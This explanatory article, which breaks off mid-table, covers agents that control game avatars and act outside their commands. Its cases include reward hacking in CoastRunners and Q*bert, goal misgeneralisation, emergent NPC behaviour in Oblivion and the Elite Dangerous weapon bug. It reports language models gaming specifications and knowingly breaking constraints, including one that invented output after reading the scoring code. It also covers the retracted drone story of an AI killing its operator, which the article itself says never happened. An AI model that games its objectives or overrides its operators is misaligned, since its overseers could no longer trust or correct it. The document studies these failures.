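# When agents that control avatars act outside their commands

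## What it means for an agent to act outside its commands

An avatar is a body in a virtual world, such as a game character, a boat on a simulated course or a jointed figure learning to walk. A person or a program can control an avatar, and a program that does so is called an agent. The operator is whoever builds, trains or instructs the agent. A command is anything used to direct the agent, such as a line of code, a number or an English sentence. Agents sometimes take out-of-scope actions, which means they make their avatars do something the operator neither asked for nor wanted, whether or not a rule forbade it.

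The documented cases date from 2005 to 2026. Over those years, how operators build agents changed almost completely, and the form of the command changed with it.

### From observation to action

All these agents run in the same loop. The software of the virtual world sends the agent an observation, which may be the pixels on a screen, a table of positions or a paragraph of text. The agent returns an action from a list, such as "walk north" or "pick up". The software carries out the action through the avatar, which changes the world, and then sends the next observation. An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The agent can affect the world only through the actions on its list, so whoever writes the list also sets an outer limit on what can go wrong.

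In commercial games, programmers have mostly written the policy by hand. Orkin (2006), in *Three States and a Plan*, said that nearly every game with any AI ran its non-player characters (NPCs), the characters controlled by the game's software, on some form of finite state machine, which is a chart of states (patrol, attack, flee) with conditions for moving between them. The NPCs in Orkin's own game, the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, instead had goals and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and they searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. Attacking requires a loaded weapon and reloading produces one, so a character with an empty weapon would plan to reload and then attack. A designer who supplies goals and actions has not seen every plan the characters might form, whereas one who draws a chart has seen every transition in it.

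In reinforcement learning nobody writes the policy at all. The operator writes a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and a training program adjusts the policy so that the return grows. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward ten steps later adds about 0.35. The sum includes only the rewards that the operator thought to write down.

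The newest kind of agent is a language model that chooses from a list of actions. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a test built on a suite of 118 two-dimensional games, is typical. At each step, the software gives the model the goal, a key to the map symbols, coordinates and the available actions, all as text. The model answers with one action and the game executes it. The command is now written in ordinary language, so it can leave things unspecified.

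### One errand, four kinds of command

Suppose an operator wants a villager in a survival game to gather wood for the winter. The command might be a written rule, such as "If the shed holds fewer than ten bundles, walk to the nearest tree and chop." It might instead be a reward of +1 whenever a bundle arrives in the shed. For a language model, it might be the sentence "Fetch ten bundles of wood and put them in the shed."

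The operator may also forbid the agent to cut the trees in the orchard. A language model can be given this rule as a sentence. An agent that learns from reward has to be given it as a penalty, say −5 per apple tree cut, and it will still cut the trees if doing so raises its total reward after the penalty. The operator can also build an action gate, a software check that blocks an action unless set conditions hold, whatever the agent decides. If a gate protects the orchard, the villager can swing the axe at an apple tree, but the tree won't be cut.

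None of these commands contains everything the operator wants. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. Here, the ideal specification is a warm house in January, with the orchard still standing and the neighbours still on speaking terms. The design specification is +1 per bundle. An onlooker can see only the revealed specification, which is one reason people argue about what a given case shows.

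### Five ways past the errand

When the villager cuts down an apple tree, it breaches an explicit prohibition. This is the easiest situation to establish, provided the prohibition reached the agent. A reward-trained agent has not learned from a ban that exists only in the operator's head or in a design document. Language models do receive such bans in words, and they break them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and carried on.

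Suppose the villager carries one bundle into the shed, takes it out, and carries it in again, earning +1 for each arrival. This behaviour satisfies the letter of the command but misses its purpose, much as an agent in a boat-racing game once circled for points and never finished the race. The 2026 taxonomy groups this with the broken constraint because in both cases the agent nominally fulfils the stated objective. For avatars, it is useful to distinguish the two, because a record of the villager's movements can show whether an axe touched an apple tree but not what the operator's purpose was.

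An agent can also pursue a different goal from the one it was given. Suppose the reward was correct, but the forest was always across the bridge during training. On a new map, the forest is on the near side. The villager still dodges the wolves and crosses the bridge safely, then stops in an empty field. Agents trained on the game CoinRun did something similar when researchers moved the coin.

A villager told to bring ten bundles of wood might bring all ten but flatten a neighbour's bean field on the way. This is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward did not count. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug without breaking the mug or anything else, and "or anything else" is the part a designer tends to leave out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) treats side effects and the gaming of rewards as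 separate problems in its set of small test worlds. The separation makes sense because the bean field is damaged even when the wood arrives and the purpose is fully met.

Finally, suppose the shed is full by noon, but the program keeps prompting the agent for its next action. The villager wanders to the next settlement and gives away the axe. No command covers this, so whether it is out of scope depends entirely on what the operator would have wanted. An operator who never considered what the villager should do once the shed was full may have no clear answer.

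Real cases often fall into more than one of these categories. A villager who pulls down the neighbour's fence and delivers the rails as firewood has both gamed the reward and done damage.

### Two terms from the research literature

Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. To fix the reward, a designer has to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Each such condition is easy to forget.

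Krakovna has kept a public list of these cases since 2018. It began with 30 entries and had about 60 by April 2020, drawn from older lists and from contributions by other researchers. The list is good evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of task and that fixing one loophole doesn't fix others. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because people submit the striking cases and nobody counts the uneventful training runs.

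Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition, which is that good and bad surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. When the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, it also found a solution that no expert had foreseen, and people admired it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test, which requires that the developers or users did not intend the action and that the action scores highly. The score can be measured, but applying the first part of the test requires knowing what the developers or users intended.

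Their experiments show that language models have the same problem as the simple agents that made it famous. They tested models from several leading companies in eight settings, none involving an avatar, and every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. In one setting, the file describing a task was empty, and a model that had read the scoring code invented a summary of the missing article in the correct format. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

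The villager in the empty field is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training reward was correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from specification gaming, which results from a poor choice of reward. Rewriting the reward would therefore not fix the villager's behaviour, but training on more varied maps might.

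Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea precise. They call the reward $R$ used in training the intended objective. If the agent earns little of it in a new environment but still acts capably, as though maximising some other reward $R'$, then $R'$ is its behavioural objective. The words "as though" need a test, and theirs compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$ through the world. One treats the policy as goal-directed:

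$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The quantity $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is how likely the path would be for an agent pursuing $R$, averaged over all candidate rewards, each weighted by its prior plausibility $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The other explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, does the same for policies treated as devices with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the intended reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities for a small gridworld. For their larger games, they proposed a plausible wrong goal and argued for it from the agent's behaviour, which is weaker evidence.

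*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one of its examples, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent chopped badly, and about ten trees usually remained. As its skill grew, it cleared most of its worlds bare and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to spare the trees when few remained. The paper counts this as goal misgeneralization, even though the same agent later learned better, because everything the agent had met up to its first peak of reward fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". In a version where the trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct and could not recover through further learning.

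### Faults, and the word "emergent"

If a villager walks into a wall for an hour because of an error in the path-finding code, that is a software fault and not one of the five situations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a malfunction more broadly, as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, which would include the flattened beans. A narrower test is whether the agent itself worked as built. Learned policies can fail this test too. When Shah, Varma and colleagues turned a trained agent's view of its world upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost its competence, so it was not pursuing a wrong goal.

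Cases that involve bugs in the surrounding world are harder to judge. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the simulator's physics made possible. The policy worked well in the simulated world, but the designer had wrongly assumed that this world obeyed ordinary mechanics. Such cases count as specification gaming.

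Writers on these cases often call behaviour "emergent", which here means only that the designers did not write it in. The "reload, then attack" plan in *F.E.A.R.* is emergent in this sense, and nobody objected to it. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for capabilities that appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information. Neither use implies intention or awareness. Shah, Varma and colleagues likewise note that a model's behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the model has no representation of that goal and no "desire" to reach it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that describing a system as ambitious or resentful, though convenient, can obscure which objective and which available actions produced the behaviour.

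### How far to trust a story

The public records of these cases vary widely in quality. The best are published logs and code, which let outsiders replay what the avatar did or run the experiment again. Research papers come next. They give the method and the figures, but the researchers choose which episodes to describe. Developers' recollections in talks and interviews are less reliable, and sometimes come years after the event and concern versions of a game that no longer exist. They may well be true, but nobody can check the details, and people tend to embellish a good anecdote as they retell it. The worst accounts describe events that never happened.

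The best-known of these dates from May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London (held on 23 and 24 May, according to PolitiFact). The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's summary of the talk. In that summary, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator gave the final go or no-go. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

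The story spread widely within days. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that outsiders cannot verify every simulation the Air Force may have run, and that nobody has traced where the thought experiment came from. But there is no evidence that the event occurred, because its only source withdrew his account.

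Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that no experiment was needed to show this. The story resembles real cases in which a reward counts the wrong thing and a penalty leaves a way round, which probably helped it spread. But no policy was trained. Somebody imagined the communication tower, and it would have taken an experiment to show whether a trained agent would have found it. The War Zone's reporter also saw that the set-up made little sense. If the drone needed a human's approval before any strike, it is unclear how it could fire on the operator, and a designer who wanted to protect the operator could have blocked the attack outright instead of deducting points for it.

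## Game characters that follow written rules: Oblivion and Elite Dangerous

Nobody ever flew the drone in Hamilton's story, but anyone with a copy of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, Bethesda's 2006 role-playing game, can still follow its townspeople through their day. The best-known stories about the townspeople come from test versions that the public never played, so these are developers' recollections. Outsiders can still check whether the stories fit the game's rules, because Bethesda also released the Construction Set, the editing tool that designers used to set up each character.

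### How Radiant AI chose what a character did

Radiant AI was Bethesda's name for the system that controlled the NPCs in *Oblivion*. In GameBanshee's *Elder Scrolls IV* interview, the developers told fans that it governed everything the NPCs did, from where they spent their days and nights to crossing a room to pick something up.

The basic command is a package, a set of instructions with conditions for when to follow them. A package has a type, such as eat, find, travel or wander, and can also have a schedule, a location and a target. *AI Package*, a page in the Construction Set guide on the fan-run Unofficial Elder Scrolls Pages (UESP), explains how the game picks one. The game goes down the character's list of packages from the top and takes the first whose schedule and conditions hold. Only one package runs at a time. Suppose a character's list is "eat at the tavern, noon to 2 p.m.",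 then "sleep at home, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.", then "wander in the square". At 1 p.m. the character eats, and at 3 p.m. it wanders. If the designer had put the wander package first, the character would never eat or sleep, because that package has no schedule and the game would always pick it.

This is simpler than the planning in *F.E.A.R.*, because the designer fixes the order of the packages in advance. It is less certain how a character will carry out a package once it has started, as the find package shows. A character with a find package goes to a place, lists the targets within reach up to a set number, and "activates" each of them. According to UESP's *Find Package*, this means the character picks up an object, opens a container, sits in a chair, or attacks a creature, depending on the target. If the target is a person, the character talks to them, or fights them if it dislikes them.

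Designers also give each character four general scores, which UESP's *AI Button* describes. Energy affects how often and how fast a character moves about. Confidence affects whether it flees from a fight, and a character with a score of 100 never flees. If a character's liking for someone is lower than its aggression score, it starts a fight with them. A character with a responsibility score below 30 will commit crimes, and one with a score of 100 can report other people's crimes even when no guard is present. The game applies responsibility to animals too, so a horse with a responsibility score will report its own theft if it saw the player mount it, which the designers presumably didn't plan.

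### From "eat" to theft, and from "find" to a fight

Suppose a designer gives a character the lunch package above but no food. At noon the character walks to the tavern, where the only food is a loaf that belongs to the innkeeper. The character leaves the loaf alone if its responsibility is high, but takes it and eats it if its responsibility is below 30. No designer wrote an instruction to steal the bread. The package set a goal without specifying how to achieve it, and only the responsibility score protected other people's property.

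The designer may have chosen that score for a different reason. According to UESP's *Oblivion:Responsibility*, merchants with a responsibility below 30 also buy stolen goods, and characters with low scores take more kindly to a player with a bad reputation. So a designer who lowers a shopkeeper's score to make him buy stolen goods also makes him willing to steal food.

Players can see this kind of theft in the released game. Ongar the World-Weary regularly steals food in Olav's Tap and Tack, an inn in Bruma, according to UESP. The two UESP pages differ only on whether a score of exactly 30 is low enough for a character to steal.

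An equally harmless command can lead to violence. Suppose a customer has an aggression score of 40 and a find package whose target is a merchant. The package produces a conversation if the customer's liking for the merchant is 55, but a fight if it is 35. A customer with a confidence of 100 will not run away from that fight. A theft can also lead to a fight, because a thief attacked over the stolen loaf may fight back unless its aggression is zero.

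These rules explain how a character sent to find something could end up killing someone. But two of the famous stories depend on a character killing someone to take an item the victim is carrying, and UESP's description of the find package includes no such step.

### The merchant, the rake and the guard

Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on *Oblivion*, told the best-known story, which GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes at length. In a quest for the Dark Brotherhood, a guild of assassins, the player can meet a shady merchant who sells a drug called skooma. During testing, the merchant was already dead when the player arrived. According to Pagliarulo, characters from the local skooma den wanted a fix, had no skooma, and were killing the merchant to get it.

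Pagliarulo's story is plausible, although the killing is easier to believe than the motive. Testers would have seen the body, but Pagliarulo did not explain how the team worked out why the addicts had attacked. Addicts who had a package to find the merchant and disliked the merchant enough would have started a fight whether or not there was any skooma to gain. Shopkeepers in the released game also keep their stock in hidden chests, so killing one doesn't necessarily yield the goods. But Pagliarulo was describing a problem in the studio's own quests, and the test versions may have contained routines that Bethesda later removed.

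In another story, one character had a rake and the goal of raking leaves, and a second had a broom and the goal of sweeping paths. The developers swapped the tools, and one character killed the other to get the right one. It is plausible that they went looking for the tools, because a character that needs a rake will look for one, and will steal one if its responsibility score is low. But another character had this rake, and UESP does not describe a routine for killing someone to get an item. The two might have fought because they disliked each other, or because one caught the other stealing.

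In the story of the hungry guard, a guard on duty went into the forest to hunt for food. The other guards left town to arrest the deserter, and the villagers, with no one left to enforce the law, looted the shops. The story as a whole is unsupported, though the first guard's departure is plausible, because a guard whose eat package ranks above the patrol package will leave the post at mealtime. The arrest requires the game to treat leaving a post as a crime. The looting is the hardest part to reconcile with the rules, because the designer sets each character's responsibility score, and UESP describes nothing that lowers it when the guards leave. Villagers with low scores would have stolen even with the guards in town, and they would have taken only what their packages required, which is much less than the contents of a shop. A designer could have added a condition that checked for guards,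 but then the looting would have followed the designer's own rule.

Some details have also changed in retelling. GameStar's *In Oblivion wurden NPCs einst so erschreckend clever, dass sie Quests ruinierten* repeats the first two stories as fact. In its version, the addicts killed the dealer when the dealer ran out of skooma, which removes the motive Pagliarulo gave. The story of the swapped rake and broom is now about a farmer who lost a tool and took a colleague's by force.

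A happier story from testing is easier to accept, because it needs only the rule that hungry characters eat. Dan Lee, the art director of *Oblivion Remastered*, also worked on the original game. Gameblog's *« Découvrir ce genre de plaisir inattendu est vraiment captivant »* recounts a story he told Nintendo Life about playing a quest in which the player must board a ship and kill its captain, and is then ambushed by two of the crew. Lee crept into the captain's cabin, took all the food, put a poisoned apple in the captain's pocket and left. Some time later the game showed that the quest was complete. When Lee congratulated Pagliarulo on the idea, Pagliarulo replied that nobody had designed it and that the game's systems just worked that way.

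The captain ate the apple because of the same kind of rule that makes Ongar go after other people's food. Nobody at Bethesda planned the captain's death or the merchant's. Pagliarulo's team objected to the merchant's death because it broke a quest, while the captain's death completed one.

### Toning it down

Pagliarulo said the team had to "consciously tone down the types of behavior" the characters carried out, because designers need some control over the scenes they create. The GamesBeat account does not list the changes, but the Construction Set allows several. A designer can raise a character's responsibility, lower its aggression, tighten the conditions on a package, or give it food so that it doesn't need to search at mealtimes. Bethesda also marked some characters that quests depended on as essential, so they fall unconscious instead of dying. This works much like an action gate,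 since other characters can attack an essential one but cannot kill it.

These measures either remove situations in which a character would need to judge which ways of getting skooma are acceptable, or limit the harm when it goes wrong. None of them lets the character make that judgment.

The GamesBeat critic thought Bethesda had given up too much by changing the settings. In more than 200 hours of play, the critic could recall only one strange incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. Otherwise the characters ate, strolled, slept and repeated the same conversations. The critic wanted at least an option to switch the earlier settings back on, but conceded that most of the wild behaviour had been theft or destruction and had left players unable to play parts of the game. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets 200 hours of ordinary play against a few incidents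 that developers chose to tell for their humour, and nobody outside Bethesda knows what an average hour in the test version was like.

Some odd behaviour in *Oblivion* comes from a scheduling error rather than from the characters' goals. UESP describes a fault in how the game handles schedules that run past midnight. A package set for 18:00 to 02:00 on a given day also runs from midnight to 02:00 at the start of that day, and again on the following evening. A watchman who turns up for a night shift a day late is following the right goal on the wrong date because of this fault. Ten years later, news reports presented a data fault in *Elite Dangerous* as a machine uprising.

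### The superweapons of Elite Dangerous

*Elite Dangerous* is an online space game from the British company Frontier, in which players fly among ships that the software controls, known as NPC ships. Its 2.1 update, The Engineers, came out on PC on 26 May 2016, according to *Elite Dangerous 2.1 "Engineers" update available 5/26 (PC) 6/2 (X1)*, a thread on the games forum NeoGAF. The update let players modify their weapons and also gave modified weapons to some NPC ships. Within days, players reported NPC ships whose weapons fired in ways no weapon in the game should and could destroy a player's ship in seconds.

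Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) described an AI that was crafting weapons its designers had never intended. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* said it was "building entirely new WMDs", and Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* said it "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself". All three articles also quoted the company's more mundane explanation. In Frontier's *NPC AI update*, the community manager Zac Antonaci blamed a networking issue and joked that the team did not suspect a "Skynet-style uprising". But he also wrote that the issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", which a reader could easily take to mean that the AI had done the merging.

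Mark Allen, the programmer who found the fault, explained it in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, a thread on Frontier's forum. A player copied the explanation on 1 June into *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), a thread on another forum, so it was public within a week of the update. Outsiders cannot inspect the code, but Allen's explanation is a far better record than a recollection years later, because he had written the code and was describing a fault that Frontier was about to fix.

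Each weapon in the game has a block of 40 to 50 values, including its rate of fire, its range and how quickly a beam fades. The program finds these values through the weapon's pointer, which holds the block's address in memory. Before the update, the pointer always led to data from the game's own files. To allow modified weapons, Allen changed the code so that the pointer could also lead to a new block, which the program built from a base weapon and a set of modifiers.

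In *Elite Dangerous*, a player's machine can have authority over an NPC ship, and that authority can move to another player's machine, for instance when the first player flies out of range. The fault arose when a particular sequence of events during this handover combined with some performance optimisations and Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function, leaving a weapon with a pointer to the wrong block of data. A stray pointer often leads to meaningless data, which crashes the program or trips an automatic check, but this one always led to the values of some real weapon, so no check caught it.

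In Allen's example, a railgun's pointer led to the values for a slugshot, a weapon that fires twelve rounds at once. The railgun used those values to decide when to fire and how much ammunition and power each shot would use and how much heat it would generate, and it requested twelve shots. The separate part of the program that produced the shots did not use the pointer and had the weapon correctly recorded as a railgun, so it produced twelve railgun shots. Sometimes these were only visual and did no damage, but occasionally all twelve were real. Allen also saw cannons that fired as fast as multi-cannons and a huge plasma accelerator that fired on every frame, like a beam laser.

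One player on the thread asked why the NPC ships had not overheated or run out of power, as a player's ship would have. Another pointed out that heat and power use also came from the other weapon. The ship fired like twelve railguns but produced the heat and used the power of one slugshot, so the game's usual limits on heavy fire did not stop it.

Players' own ships never had this fault, because a player's ship never passes to another machine. Someone testing the game alone would therefore have been unlikely to see it. The existing checks tested only whether the weapon data was valid, and it was. Catching the fault would have required a check that the data belonged to that weapon.

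### What the pilots had to do with it

The program that flew an NPC ship chose a target, aimed and fired as it would have with an ordinary railgun. It did not combine any weapons, and nothing in Allen's account suggests that it could tell a hybrid from a normal one. The simulated robot with the hooked legs was different, because training strengthened whatever movements exploited the physics error. In *Elite Dangerous*, hybrids appeared wherever a handover went wrong, even when the result was a harmless flash on one screen, and no process favoured the powerful ones.

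The same test distinguishes the superweapons from the killing of the skooma merchant. If Pagliarulo was right about the motive, the addicts would not have killed the merchant without the goal of getting skooma. Changing an *Elite* pilot's goals might have kept it from shooting, but its railgun would still have had a slugshot's values. So Bethesda had to restrict what its characters did, while Frontier could correct a pointer without changing its pilots.

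Frontier had also made those pilots better on purpose, so after the update a player who lost a ship to an NPC could not easily tell whether a better pilot or an impossible weapon was responsible. Before the release, Michael had announced large improvements to high-ranked NPC pilots in one of the company's development updates. They would hold back missiles and torpedoes until the target's shields were down. When they lost their own shields, they would flee, stay out of range until the shields recovered, and then attack again. They would also make fewer deliberate mistakes, and they had a new way to counter players who fought while flying backwards.

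Frontier's first response did not separate the two either. In a post to players, Frontier announced that it was removing almost all Engineers upgrades from NPC ships that day. Players on the other forum were discussing the change by the evening of 31 May. This weakened the NPCs, as Frontier intended, but it also made the fault rarer, because sessions with fewer modified weapons had fewer faulty ones. Fewer complaints afterwards would not have shown which of the two had been the problem.

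The fix itself came in a patch on 3 June, the date on which AndyB (2016) copied the official notes to a players' forum. In those notes, Brett C, in *Elite Dangerous: Horizons update 2.01.02*, listed the repair of the hybrid weapons separately from three other changes to NPCs. Together with the earlier posts, the list makes it possible to sort out what players had run into:

| What players met | Where it came from | What Frontier did |
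|---|---|---|
| Pilots who fought better | Deliberate change | Kept it |
| Modified weapons on NPC ships | Deliberate change | Removed almost all of them by 31 May |
| Hybrid weapons | Data fault | Fixed it on 3 June |
| Large numbers of high-ranked pilots | Balance setting | Made them rarer on 3 June |
| Attacks on players from the same superpower | Rule for choosing targets | Changed the rule on 3 June |

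Antonaci had insisted that the AI "has in no way been reduced", and the patch notes are consistent with that. Players would meet fewer of the best pilots, but Brett C listed no change to how well any of them fought.

The change to the targeting rule received far less attention than the superweapons, although it comes closer to an out-of-scope action. PCGamesN's *Elite fights back against AI's "Skynet style uprising"* reported players' complaints that NPC ships attacked them when they had no bounty and no cargo worth stealing. According to the patch notes, some pilots that were supposed to attack only opposing powers, the game's political factions, had also been attacking players whose power belonged to the same superpower as their own. The pilots did select these targets, using a rule that counted too many players as enemies. Brett C did not say how many of the unprovoked attacks the rule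 explained.

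## The racing boat that never finished: CoastRunners

The pilots in *Elite Dangerous* chose their targets by a rule that someone at Frontier had written. In the same year, the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The agent's only command was to maximize the game's score, and nobody wrote it rules for steering, overtaking or finishing.

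OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the result. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect performance in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

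The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, which the agent had no reason to do, so its higher score doesn't mean it steered better.

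The people who ran the experiment wrote the post, and they explain that the boat could collect the same targets again because the targets come back. They don't name the learning algorithm or say how many agents OpenAI trained, so it is unclear whether most agents would have found the lagoon. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites work on similar loops in three Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist), where agents went round in circles for a small repeated reward.

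The boat's behavior did not depend on a bug in the game, but an agent playing the arcade game Q\*bert found one. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained policies with an evolution strategy. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a policy, played a game with each, and blended the 50 best into the next policy. One policy completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms started to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers did not know why. The same policy triggered the bug in 8 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they began.

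Another of their policies, which didn't rely on a bug, jumped off the platform whenever an enemy was right beside it, and the enemy followed and died. The kill earned enough points to regain the lost life, so the agent kept doing this instead of trying to finish the level.

Evolution keeps the copies that score highest, whether their points come from skill or from a bug. Neither Q\*bert policy was as clearly out of scope as the boat, because the task in this kind of benchmark is to score points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported the million points as an unprecedented score.

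### Why circling was the right answer

A small example with invented numbers shows why a well-trained agent would circle. Suppose that finishing the race pays 100 points and takes 60 steps. Near the start is a loop that takes 20 steps and pays 30 points each time round, for as long as the boat keeps going. With a discount of 0.99, finishing is worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 55$$

and circling for ever is worth

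$$30\,(0.99^{20} + 0.99^{40} + 0.99^{60} + \dots) = 30 \times \frac{0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99^{20}} \approx 135.$$

An agent that maximises its return will therefore circle, and a better learning algorithm will only make this more certain. It doesn't need to circle for long, because three laps take the same 60 steps as the race and are worth 61. With these rewards, circling earns a higher return than finishing at any discount between 0 and 1, so changing the discount wouldn't help.

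The designer could raise the reward for finishing above about 246 points, so that finishing was worth more than looping endlessly. Or the designer could make each target give points only once, and the boat would do one lap for its 30 points and then finish the race. Either change is easy for a designer who knows about the loop, but OpenAI learned of the lagoon by watching the trained agent.

### Bonuses that cannot pay for a loop

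An obvious remedy is to add a bonus for progress along the course. Researchers call this reward shaping and mostly use it to speed up learning when the real reward is far away. Careless shaping creates new loops. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

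Klassen reduces the problem to a row of squares. The rider loses 1 point for each step, gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, and gets 100 once for reaching it. A step forward and a step back therefore earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point. If future points are not discounted, a rider who moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one who reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ of the world a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

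$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})].$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

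If the boat circles forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The total is the same if the boat finishes, provided the designer has set the potential of the finish to zero. Since every route from the start collects the same total, the bonus cannot make a loop better than the finish if it wasn't better already. In Klassen's row of squares, the rider now gets a bonus of 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so the round trip still loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

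Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other kind of change may produce an optimal policy that is bad at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the world in question. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

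But potential-based shaping would not have fixed CoastRunners. It prevents the bonus from changing which behavior the original reward favors, and in CoastRunners the original reward favored circling. If the start of the invented race has a potential of −40 and the finish 0, the shaping adds 40 to the value of both finishing and circling. Finishing is then worth 95 and circling 175, so the boat still circles.

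Potential-based shaping also doesn't always speed up learning. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found it only marginally faster than ordinary shaping. But the potential-based terms were easier to tune because they were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan and colleagues studied how the effects of a faulty reward change as the agent gets better. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated worlds, called proxy rewards because each stands in for what the designer wants. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a "true" reward not used in training. Two of the worlds have something like an avatar, with cars on a highway in one and the plane from the Atari game Riverraid in the other. In the remaining two, the agent sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak or doses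 insulin for a patient with diabetes.

They made agents more capable mainly by making the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The table gives their verdict on each proxy. "Sudden" means that the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

| World | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
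| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed, not commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
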